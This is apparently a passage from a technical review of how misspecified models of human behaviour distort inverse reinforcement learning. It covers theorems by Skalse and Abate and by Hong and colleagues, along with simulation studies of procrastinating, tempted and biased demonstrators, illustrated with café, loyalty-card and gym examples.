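- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. The person gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves.
- S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. If a café's daily special is equally likely to be coffee or tea, valuing them at 2 and 0 has the same effect on whether she orders it as valuing them at 1 each.

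A behavioural model f is robust to g if every R_h that satisfies the equation is equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* is. To exclude odd cases, the definition also requires that the observer get an answer equivalent to R\* when its model is right, and that g never produce a policy that f cannot explain.

### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors three common models tolerate: optimality, Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that a person maximises her total reward plus a weight α times the randomness of her choices, including future ones. Such a person may favour an action that earns less reward but leaves more options open later.

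| Observer's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the observer can't recover the ranking even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong inverse temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but the condition has no simple description | A wrong weight α only |

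The middle column shows that an observer who wrongly assumes the Boltzmann formula can still infer the right optimal policies. This happens, for example, when a person takes the best action 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

Someone who is still learning can easily violate the condition. The newcomers who have had five cups at café A and one at café B expect A's coffee to be worth 0.67 of its true value and B's to be worth 0.20 of its true value, so they go to A more often unless B's coffee is at least 3.4 times as good. If B's coffee is better by a smaller factor, the observer wrongly infers that they prefer A's.

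None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. The same holds for almost any sensible model, because the proof requires only that potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. But in this framework two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so a trivial difference counts as much as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that if the assumed discount factor was nearly right, the inferred optimal policies would "presumably" be similar to the true ones.

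### Measuring the size of the error

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. The ordinary distance between two reward functions, called reward loss, would be misleading because it can be large when one function is just a harmless rescaling of the other, and tiny when a reward changes from 0.001 to −0.001, which reverses the preference.

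STARC measures the distance between two reward functions. For each function, it takes the smallest version that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce and scales that version to length 1. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means that both reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in exactly opposite orders. The distance also limits regret. If a system improves its policy according to one reward function, its loss under the other, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

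Using this measure, Skalse and Abate stated exactly which errors in the Boltzmann and entropy models leave the inferred rewards close to the true ones. The inferred rewards are always within a distance ε of the true ones if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for someone whose values differ from hers by at most ε. An error in the model is therefore harmless when it has the same effect on behaviour as a small change in values. The size of the change in behaviour is a poor guide to whether an error is harmless.

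They proved this last point for every continuous behavioural model, in which a small change in rewards causes only a small change in the policy. Boltzmann choice is an example. If a customer with an inverse temperature of 1 values coffee 0.02 more than tea, Boltzmann choice predicts that she orders coffee 50.5% of the time. If a slight habit reduces that to 49.5%, the observer infers that she values tea 0.02 more, which is a STARC distance of 1 from the truth. With a continuous model, however strictly we limit the gap between actual and predicted behaviour, the distance can still be 1.

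This result is less alarming than it looks, because she would lose only 0.02 per cup if a system served her tea. The STARC error is the largest possible because STARC measures loss as a share of what is at stake. Requiring rewards of a certain size would not exclude such cases, because potential shaping can add large rewards that cancel out and leave her behaviour almost random. But for Boltzmann choice, the construction always uses people who are nearly indifferent, so it gives little reason to worry about someone who orders coffee nine times out of ten.

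### A slightly wrong discount factor

The result for discount factors does not need an indifferent person. Skalse and Abate explain it with an environment of three states, in which someone can go straight from the first state to the last or pass through the middle one. A café's loyalty card has the same structure. A customer can buy the card this week and collect free drinks next week, or do neither. Suppose that buying the card feels like a loss of 17, the drinks are worth 20, and doing neither is worth 0. If her weekly discount factor is 0.9, the card is worth

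−17 + 0.9 × 20 = 1.

With an inverse temperature of 1, she buys it 73% of the time.

An observer has the right choice rule and inverse temperature but assumes a discount factor of 0.8. From the 73%, it correctly works out that the card as a whole is worth 1 to her. It then needs a reward a for buying the card and a reward b for the drinks such that a + 0.8b = 1, which infinitely many pairs satisfy.

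| Reward function | Buying the card | Drinks next week | Card's worth at 0.8 | Card's worth at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true rewards | −17 | 20 | −1 | 1 |
| She likes the drinks a little more | −17 | 22.5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| She just enjoys buying cards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She enjoys buying cards and hates the drinks | 17 | −20 | 1 | −1 |

The last three rows predict her behaviour perfectly under the observer's model, and potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.8 turns any of them into any other. They are not equivalent at a discount factor of 0.9. A system that adopted the last row and then planned with her real discount factor would advise her not to buy a card she wants.

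A more accurate discount factor does not remove the problem. If the observer assumes 0.899, rewards of 1,799 for buying the card and −2,000 for the drinks also make the purchase worth 1, but at 0.9 they make it worth −1. Skalse and Abate proved that the same problem arises in every environment where actions affect what happens next. An observer that allows every reward function can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, however close the two discount factors are. That is a large error, but smaller than their description of it as nearly orthogonal suggests. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised reward functions, while orthogonal ones are about 0.71 apart.

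The 2024 theorem shows that the earlier guess about nearly correct discount factors can fail. This matters in practice because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so no observer will have exactly the right figure. But the counterexamples become more extreme as the discount factors get closer to each other. At a discount factor of 0.899, the reversal only happens if the observer believes that a week's free drinks are worth less than −1,000 to someone for whom the whole card is worth 1. A limit of 100 on the size of any reward would exclude that case, but the reversal would still be possible for a customer to whom the card was worth only 0.01.

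Wrong transition probabilities cause the same kind of error. Suppose the daily special is equally likely to be coffee or tea, but the observer believes it is coffee 60% of the time. A customer's behaviour shows that ordering the special is worth 1 to her. The observer could infer that coffee is worth 11 to her and tea −14, since 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 14 = 1. With the real probabilities, those values make the special worth −1.5. Skalse and Abate proved that the STARC distance can again reach 0.5 however small the error in the probabilities.

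In another of their examples, a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right may carry her diagonally up or down. Two reward functions both give her an average of 1 for stepping right and −1 for stepping left, so they predict the same behaviour. Without the slipping, one rewards her for going right and the other for going left.

The transition result is relevant to learning because people act on what they believe about their surroundings. A newcomer who thinks the special is usually coffee behaves as she would in a town where it usually is coffee. An observer that uses the real probabilities to model her has therefore misspecified the transition function she acts on.

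### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues started from a narrower problem. They describe the reward function by a set of parameters θ, which might be a single number such as the value of the free drinks. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable under its model. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the values by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

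log(true probability of a choice / probability the model gives it)

over the choices the person actually makes. It is zero if the model's probabilities are right and grows as they get worse.

Their first theorem is negative. Take any environment with continuous actions, any model, any recorded data and any limit on the divergence, however small. Some demonstrator then stays within the limit in every situation and for every value of θ, and yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible squared distance. The demonstrator must also be someone for whom each recorded action was the most likely one. (The printed constant is slightly too strong. If the inferred value is in the middle of the range, no true value is that far away, and the construction guarantees only a quarter.)

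In the paper's example, a person chooses a single action between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the proportion of milk in a cup, and θ is her ideal proportion. The data consist of one cup that is all milk, so the observer infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0 and she likes her coffee black, but people with a θ below 0.001 have a powerful urge to pour almost exactly the recorded amount. The urge covers such a narrow range of amounts that it hardly changes their behaviour overall, so the divergence between the observer's model and the true one stays small.

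Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide with the actions the observer happened to record. The theorem concerns a demonstrator selected to fit data that already exist, whereas a real demonstrator produces the data. A second recording of the same person would almost certainly show different amounts of milk.

Their second theorem averages over the data sets that the person might produce. It requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to be strongly concave in θ. Plotted against θ, the log-probability of every choice must curve downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the true policy and the observer's model, and prove that

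expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence is measured only in situations the person actually meets and only at the true value of θ, so the observer's model can be badly wrong about people with other values without weakening the guarantee.

With unlimited data, the observer chooses the θ that fits best. The true θ fits worse than a perfect model by exactly the divergence, so it fits worse than the observer's choice by at most the divergence. Strong concavity means that the fit falls by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best θ. The squared distance between the true θ and the observer's choice is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence. Only the observer's model has to be strongly log-concave for this argument to hold.

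In the café example, suppose A's and B's coffee are both worth 1, but the observer knows only A's value and that B's is between 0 and 2. The inverse temperature is 2, so c is 0.42. For newcomers who have had five cups at A and one at B, the divergence between their choices and the observer's model is 0.10. The theorem limits the error to 0.69, and the actual error is 0.47. If they have had three cups at B instead of one, the divergence drops to 0.017, the limit to 0.28, and the actual error to 0.18. Because the theorem limits the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

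The constant c is small when people choose very reliably, because someone who takes A 99.9% of the time reveals little about how much better A is. If B's coffee could be worth anything from −1 to 3, c would be 0.07 and the limits would be about two and a half times as large.

### Chocolate, vanilla and where log-concavity fails

Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with an ice cream example. If a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. More generally, once an increase in θ has made an action less attractive, a further increase must not make it attractive again.

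A small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. In one example, set in a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Similarly, suppose two cafés stand at the top of a hill, one worth θ to a customer and the other worth 10 − θ, and a third café at the bottom is always worth 6. She goes uphill if θ is 1, downhill if it is 5, and uphill if it is 9. An observer who sees her climb the hill finds two separate ranges of θ that explain it, and a small error in the model can move the observer's estimate from one range to the other.

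Log-concavity can easily fail in sequential decisions, because the value of a step depends on the best of several possible outcomes. Hong and colleagues report that many natural biases still gave log-concave models in their tests on grids and in a Lunar Lander game, and that the error in the rewards rose with the error in the model, as the theorem predicts. They warn that an observer who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that nobody has shown whether it usually holds.

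### Why both results can be true

Hong and colleagues also have a result about discount factors, and it seems to contradict the one from Skalse and Abate. If the person discounts by γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, then the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. Together with the second theorem, this means that the error in θ goes to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. Skalse and Abate proved that no degree of closeness is enough.

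The loyalty card example is consistent with both theorems. Suppose the observer knows that buying the card costs the customer 17 and only has to infer the value θ of the free drinks. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.8, it solves −17 + 0.8θ = 1 and gets 22.5 instead of 20. If it assumes 0.899, it gets 20.02. The error shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. Knowing the cost of the card also rules out the reward functions that caused the reversal, which gave large positive rewards for buying it.

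Hong and colleagues assume that a single true θ exists and that the observer could find it with the right model. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, which they make to separate misspecification from non-identifiability. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, so the observer faces both problems at once. Many reward functions that are equivalent under the assumed discount factor differ under the real one. The observer, to whom the choice among them seems harmless, could therefore pick a bad one, and the data would not rule it out.

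Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that their negative results might not hold for a restricted set of reward functions. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong does no harm. In 2024 they added that the restricted set has to contain the true reward function, which is hard to ensure.

Suppose the customer with the card enjoys supporting the café, so that buying the card feels like a loss of only 8, and the drinks are worth 10. The card is still worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. An observer that assumes a loss of 17 and has exactly the right discount factor infers that the drinks are worth 20, double their true value. The error comes from fixing the loss at 17, the same restriction that protected the observer from a wrong discount factor.

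The two groups also want different guarantees. Skalse and Abate want one that holds for every possible reward function, so a single counterexample defeats it. They suggest that an observer with good prior knowledge could settle for a guarantee that covers a set of likely reward functions and so holds with high probability. Hong and colleagues guarantee only a small average error for a person with a particular θ. Their distance between parameters doesn't measure harm either. They chose it because nobody can rule out an environment in which a small error in the rewards has large consequences without knowing where a system will use the inferred rewards.

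The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the formula limits the divergence to 40, whereas the newcomers who had barely tried café B had a divergence of 0.10. The formula shows that the error disappears in the end, but it guarantees almost nothing given how uncertain researchers are about human discounting. Finding the size of the error in a particular case requires calculating or simulating it.

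### Watching people in more than one environment

An observer can also reduce the ambiguity by collecting different data. Suppose it also sees how often the customer buys a card that pays out after two weeks. That card is worth −17 + 0.81 × 20 = −0.8 to her. An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.8 now has two equations, a + 0.8b = 1 and a + 0.64b = −0.8. Their only solution is −8 for buying the card and 11.25 for the drinks. These values are wrong, but they have the right signs, and an observer using them would recommend the one-week card she wants.

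A card that pays out after three weeks would reveal the mistake. The observer predicts that she buys it 9.6% of the time, but she buys it 8.2% of the time. With enough data, the observer could tell that no pair of rewards fits all three cards at a discount factor of 0.8.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method for choosing the environments in which to watch an expert. The observer knows the transition probabilities of several environments and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It watches the expert once in each environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that would be most informative about the weights it is least sure of. The loss from using the inferred rewards in any of the environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds.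 In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn equally transferable rewards.

Villin and colleagues' main guarantees assume that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known inverse temperature. If this assumption fails, for instance because the inverse temperature is wrong, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This agrees with Hong and colleagues, and for a similar reason, since in both cases the observer knows the form of the reward function in advance. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong inverse temperature does no harm, because it only rescales the rewards and leaves the ranking of policies intact. It matters here because Villin and colleagues score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, and rescaling the rewards changes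 the balance between the two.

### People whose preferences change with time

All these results assume exponential discounting, in which each week of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward at time t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so the reward's value falls steeply at first and more slowly later.

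Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym example to illustrate the consequences. Joining has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the benefits of exercise are worth 30 and come one step later. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a person who expects to follow it joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home instead. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

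Suppose a woman buys a gym membership because she wants to get fit, but then doesn't exercise. An observer that assumes exponential discounting and optimal behaviour can't infer that she joined to get fit, because someone with consistent preferences who joined for that reason would go on to exercise. It has to conclude that she values the membership itself, or going home after buying it.

Using the right kind of discounting does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate defined three behavioural models for people who discount non-exponentially, because it isn't obvious what the best policy is for someone whose preferences change. They found that for any non-exponential form of discounting, IRL can't in general recover enough about the rewards to identify the correct optimal policy. This non-identifiability holds even if the observer's model is exactly right.

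### People whose beliefs change with time

Skalse and Abate's theorems on misspecification treat the policy as fixed in each state. They can describe a newcomer at one stage of her learning, but not how the error changes as she learns. A theory of that change would have to cover her beliefs as well as her rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) is a step towards such a theory. It examines how much behaviour reveals about an agent's model of the world, including its beliefs about the rewards and everything else in its environment. The aim is to find the set of actions the agent might take in a new situation, given what the observer still doesn't know about those beliefs.

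Other researchers try to make the inference procedure less dependent on the model. Skalse and Abate cite Viano and colleagues, who designed an IRL algorithm to cope better with wrong transition probabilities. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a system to map behaviour directly to rewards. The system needs no explicit behavioural model, but it must assume that people pursue unknown rewards the same way they pursue known ones. Training it on people who have mastered their tasks would build in the same mistake about newcomers as before.

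## Simulation experiments with biased decision-makers

The theorems show how badly a wrong model can mislead an observer in the worst case, but not how much error common human failings such as procrastination or overconfidence cause. Researchers study this with simulations. They write a program that acts as the demonstrator, give it a reward function and a bias, and pass its behaviour to an observer. Because they chose the reward function, they can measure exactly how far the observer's estimate is from it.

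Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why volunteers can't replace simulated decision-makers in these experiments. Researchers can't choose a volunteer's biases or look up her true reward function. They could ask her to report it, but they would then have to make assumptions about the biases in her report, and they couldn't tell from the experiment if those assumptions were wrong. However, simulation only shows what would follow if people had the simulated biases.

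### A procrastinator who looks indifferent

Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on the choices of an imaginary woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can wait, which has a utility of 0, or work, which has an immediate utility of −1 and later brings her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She can't get the reward after day nine. The observer knows the immediate utility of working and has to infer R. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

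An optimal planner would work on day one if R were larger than the cost, because delay only shrinks the reward, and would never work if R were smaller. An observer that assumes optimal planning plus an unknown amount of random noise therefore treats every day of waiting as evidence that Alice doesn't care.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast that evidence builds up. Suppose the observer initially thinks Alice is equally likely to want the task done or not. If she wants it done, working now is always slightly better than working later, so under Boltzmann choice she waits with a probability of at most one half each day. The probability of six waits in a row is then at most 1/64, or about 1.6%. If she doesn't want it done and waits with a probability of 95% each day, the probability of six waits is about 74%. After seeing six waits, the observer therefore assigns a probability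 of about 98% to Alice not wanting the task done.

In Steinhardt and Evans's own calculation, the observer also infers the amount of noise, and by day six is again very confident that R is too small to make working worthwhile. An assistant that acted on this conclusion could remove the paper from her calendar three days before the deadline.

When Alice works on day nine, the observer's estimate of R returns almost to its starting value. Under the observer's model, only a very noisy person would wait eight times and then work, and such a person's choices provide almost no information about what she wants. After nine days, the observer has therefore learned almost nothing about R and wrongly infers that Alice acts nearly at random.

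Steinhardt and Evans compared this with an observer that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which produced the unused gym membership. Suppose R is 2.5 and arrives a day after the work, and Alice discounts with k = 1. Ignoring the tiny penalty, she values working today at −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. She faces the same comparison each morning and keeps waiting until day nine, the last day, when she works because 0.25 is better than nothing.

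An observer that includes even the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically never becomes confident that she doesn't care, because if she does discount this way, she could care quite a lot and still wait eight days. With a longer deadline, the two observers would disagree even more.

For the first eight days, an observer that thinks Alice doesn't care predicts her correctly every time. Similarly, when a person spends 99 days on boring work, a system that wrongly infers they enjoy it loses only 1% in accuracy. The longer a goal takes to reach, the smaller the share of a person's actions that distinguish wanting the goal from liking the routine. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on those. For Alice, that would mean predicting what she does on the last day. But an observer has little reason to single out that day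 unless it already suspects that people put off things they care about.

### Inferring beliefs and temptations along with preferences

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases at the same time. Their agents walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each place gives an immediate reward and a delayed one, so the model can represent someone who is tempted by donuts when they are near the store, even though they would be better off eating elsewhere.

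The agents discount hyperbolically and are either naive or sophisticated. A naive agent sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut store she passes on the way. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. When predicting her next choice, the naive agent keeps counting delays from the present, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0, as she will when she gets there.

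In one test, the agent makes three trips, two to the donut store and one to the vegetarian café by a longer route. From these trips, Evans and colleagues' observer assigns a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. An observer whose model leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

Although the agents are simulated, this test has no true reward function to check against. Evans and colleagues compared their observer with human judges instead, and they list finding a better standard as a priority. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show what most people would infer, but it does show that many of them don't simply count visits.

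People's explanations depended on what they knew. A group of 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the vegetarian café twice, and knew that she had accurate information, gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, without that background, wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that she didn't know the nearer donut store was open, that she thought the noodle shop was open when it wasn't, or that she just liked one donut store better. The Bayesian observer also ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. Temptation explains the naive agent's route only if she likes the café enough to set out for it but not enough to walk past the donuts, and the observer assigns lower probability to an explanation that works only for a narrow range of values.

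So an observer can read behaviour roughly as people do, provided someone has put the right biases on its list.

### When a known bias helps

One might expect a biased person to be harder to read than an optimal one, even for an observer that knows the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that the opposite can happen. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation for optimal planning:

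V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An optimal planner finds these values by repeating the update until they stop changing. Chan and colleagues created eight biases by changing one part of the update at a time.

| Part of the update | Resulting biases |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise |
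| Transition probabilities | Misjudging how much is up to chance; optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Loss aversion, with less sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Two forms of short-sightedness; hyperbolic discounting |

Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the bias and its strength and did the Bayesian calculation exactly. They scored the observer by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with an optimal demonstrator. Strong optimism helped most, followed by the belief that all the possible outcomes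 of an action are almost equally likely.

The statistical comparison used the best setting of each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result shows that a bias can help but not that it usually does.

A bias helps inference when it makes a person's behaviour vary more with what she wants. An optimal customer who prefers coffee to tea always orders coffee, however slight her preference. A Boltzmann customer sometimes orders tea, and an observer that knows her inverse temperature can infer the strength of her preference from how often she does. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments an optimal person's behaviour reveals nothing about which reward function she has, while a Boltzmann-rational person's full policy reveals it completely.

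They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver merges into another lane and plans three, five or seven steps ahead. An observer that guesses by giving each of the four possible reward functions equal probability has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true rewards | Similarity of inferred and true rewards | Score when driving by the inferred rewards |
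|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

(The third column converts the log loss into a probability. The last two columns come from a different inference method, which produces a single estimate, and both have a maximum of 1.)

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so the observer learned almost nothing from them. Among the short-sighted drivers, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, which revealed their preferences. The two measures of error also differ widely in the last row. The inferred rewards have little in common with the true ones, but a car that followed them would still score 0.856, because most of the candidate reward functions lead to similar driving.

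### When the assumed bias is wrong

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with an inverse temperature of 10. This assumption did far more harm than any difference between the biases, in both the random environments and the driving simulator. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

Evidence can make an observer worse off than guessing because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. With four candidates, a guess gives the true one a probability of 25%, for a log loss of 1.39. If a wrong model lowers that probability to 1%, the log loss is 4.6. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a nearby reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for her to consider. The observer assumes that she considered both, so it infers that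 the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

Holding the inverse temperature fixed probably made this worse. In Alice's case, the observer could raise its estimate of the noise, and on day nine it returned to its prior instead of staying confidently wrong. This limits the error but doesn't recover her values.

An inexact model of the bias can still help the observer. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann choice. An observer also did better if it knew the demonstrator was short-sighted but assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, for example a low discount factor when the demonstrator actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

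A wrong model sometimes fits behaviour so poorly that a designer has reason to doubt it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes such a case, using a simulated driver with limited attention. The observer starts with the driver's true rewards, which penalise hitting cones and parked cars, and can add extra rewards and adjust the noise and the discount rate to fit the driving as well as possible. In one simple scenario, no such combination captures how the driver behaves. But this warning depends on limiting the extra rewards, because an observer that could reward any action in any state could explain the driving by assuming that the driver wanted to do exactly that.

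### Grids, a landing game and ten human pilots

Hong and colleagues ran experiments to test whether their reassuring theorem describes what happens with natural biases. The theorem uses the error in the predicted choices to set an upper limit on the error in the inferred values. The first environments were three grids of 8 by 4 squares, each with a goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1, and lava that traps anyone who enters. The waypoint also ends the journey, so the demonstrator must choose between a small safe reward and a larger one that is harder to reach. Moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The observer is given everything except the value of the goal, which it assumes is between 1 and 4.

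One group of demonstrators underestimated how often moves go wrong and headed past the lava towards the goal even when the waypoint was close and safe. Another group had a discount factor below the true 0.98 and settled for the waypoint. The observer assumed that all of them had accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.98.

In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew as the demonstrators' choices diverged from the observer's model, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues saw no case in which a small divergence caused a large error. The size of the false belief predicted the error less well. In one grid, the same misjudgement of chance changed the demonstrator's behaviour more than in the others, and the error in the inferred value also grew faster.

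They repeated the test in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the pilot flew. Simulated pilots who misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways landed short of the pad, and the errors again rose together. The same was true of half-trained pilots, who are an example of demonstrators still learning.

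For the last experiment, Hong and colleagues recruited ten people they worked with at Berkeley as pilots. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a single network to imitate the ten people's pooled flights and used it as the true human policy. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-optimal flying with the network's flying. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the share of human flying increased. The result was similar when they kept the observer's model near-optimal and varied the demonstrator instead.

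This is weaker evidence about people than it sounds. The imitation network averages over ten pilots who may have made different mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how well an observer would infer any one pilot's reward. Mixing in more of the true policy also guarantees that the model improves everywhere at once, while a psychologist who corrects one mistake in a real model may leave another in place. Finally, the observer had only one number to infer in all these tests, whereas Skalse and Abate's worst cases, such as the customer who seems to enjoy buying loyalty cards, need at least two unknown rewards that can trade off against each other.

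### Learning the bias from data

Adding biases to the observer's list one by one is risky because the observer may still attribute behaviour to the wrong bias and so infer the wrong values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the work takes longer. An observer that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

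Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They used a value iteration network, a neural network with an approximate Bellman update built in, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network is differentiable, so an observer can use gradient descent, which makes many small corrections. The observer can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrator's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

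Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem rules out learning both without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made two. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption, since people may have different habits in different areas of life. That still leaves the sign-flipped account, so they added one of two further premises, each with its own algorithm:

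- In Algorithm 1, the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards for some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 of these and then infers the rewards for 1,000 others.
- In Algorithm 2, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks.

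The tasks were random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. Six of the twelve demonstrators chose the best action according to their own plans. One of these was optimal, and the others were naive or sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six demonstrators were noisy versions of the same planners. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. The first two columns below show the averages of their figures for each group of six.

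| Observer's planner | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
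| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal choice | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Algorithm 1, which learns the planner, earned on average about ten percentage points more than the better of the two methods that assume one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of the network "dwarfed" this benefit. Their main evidence is the optimal demonstrator, for whom an exact planner earned 98.1% and Algorithm 1 only 86.9%. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions also did better than a network that had learned the bias when demonstrators were biased but not noisy.

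The loss from using the network is clearest in the column without noise. The first and last rows make essentially the same assumption about the demonstrator, but the network earned about nine points less than the exact planner. Learning the bias gained almost nothing over assuming optimality in that column, and about eight points over assuming Boltzmann choice when demonstrators were noisy. The loss from approximation was therefore about as large as the gain from learning, so "dwarfed" is too strong to describe the whole table. The exact planner also failed badly with noisy demonstrators, earning 8.7% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational but otherwise unbiased. A fairer comparison would need an exact planner that allows for noise.

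Chan and colleagues similarly attribute the small benefit to the network's brittleness. In their own experiments, they used perfect models of each bias to find out how much a better method could gain.

### The best predictor had the wrong values

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each observer predicted the demonstrator's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different wall positions. The results for the optimal demonstrator are nearly the reverse of the results for values.

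| Observer's planner | Moves predicted correctly | Share of true reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Algorithm 2 | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |

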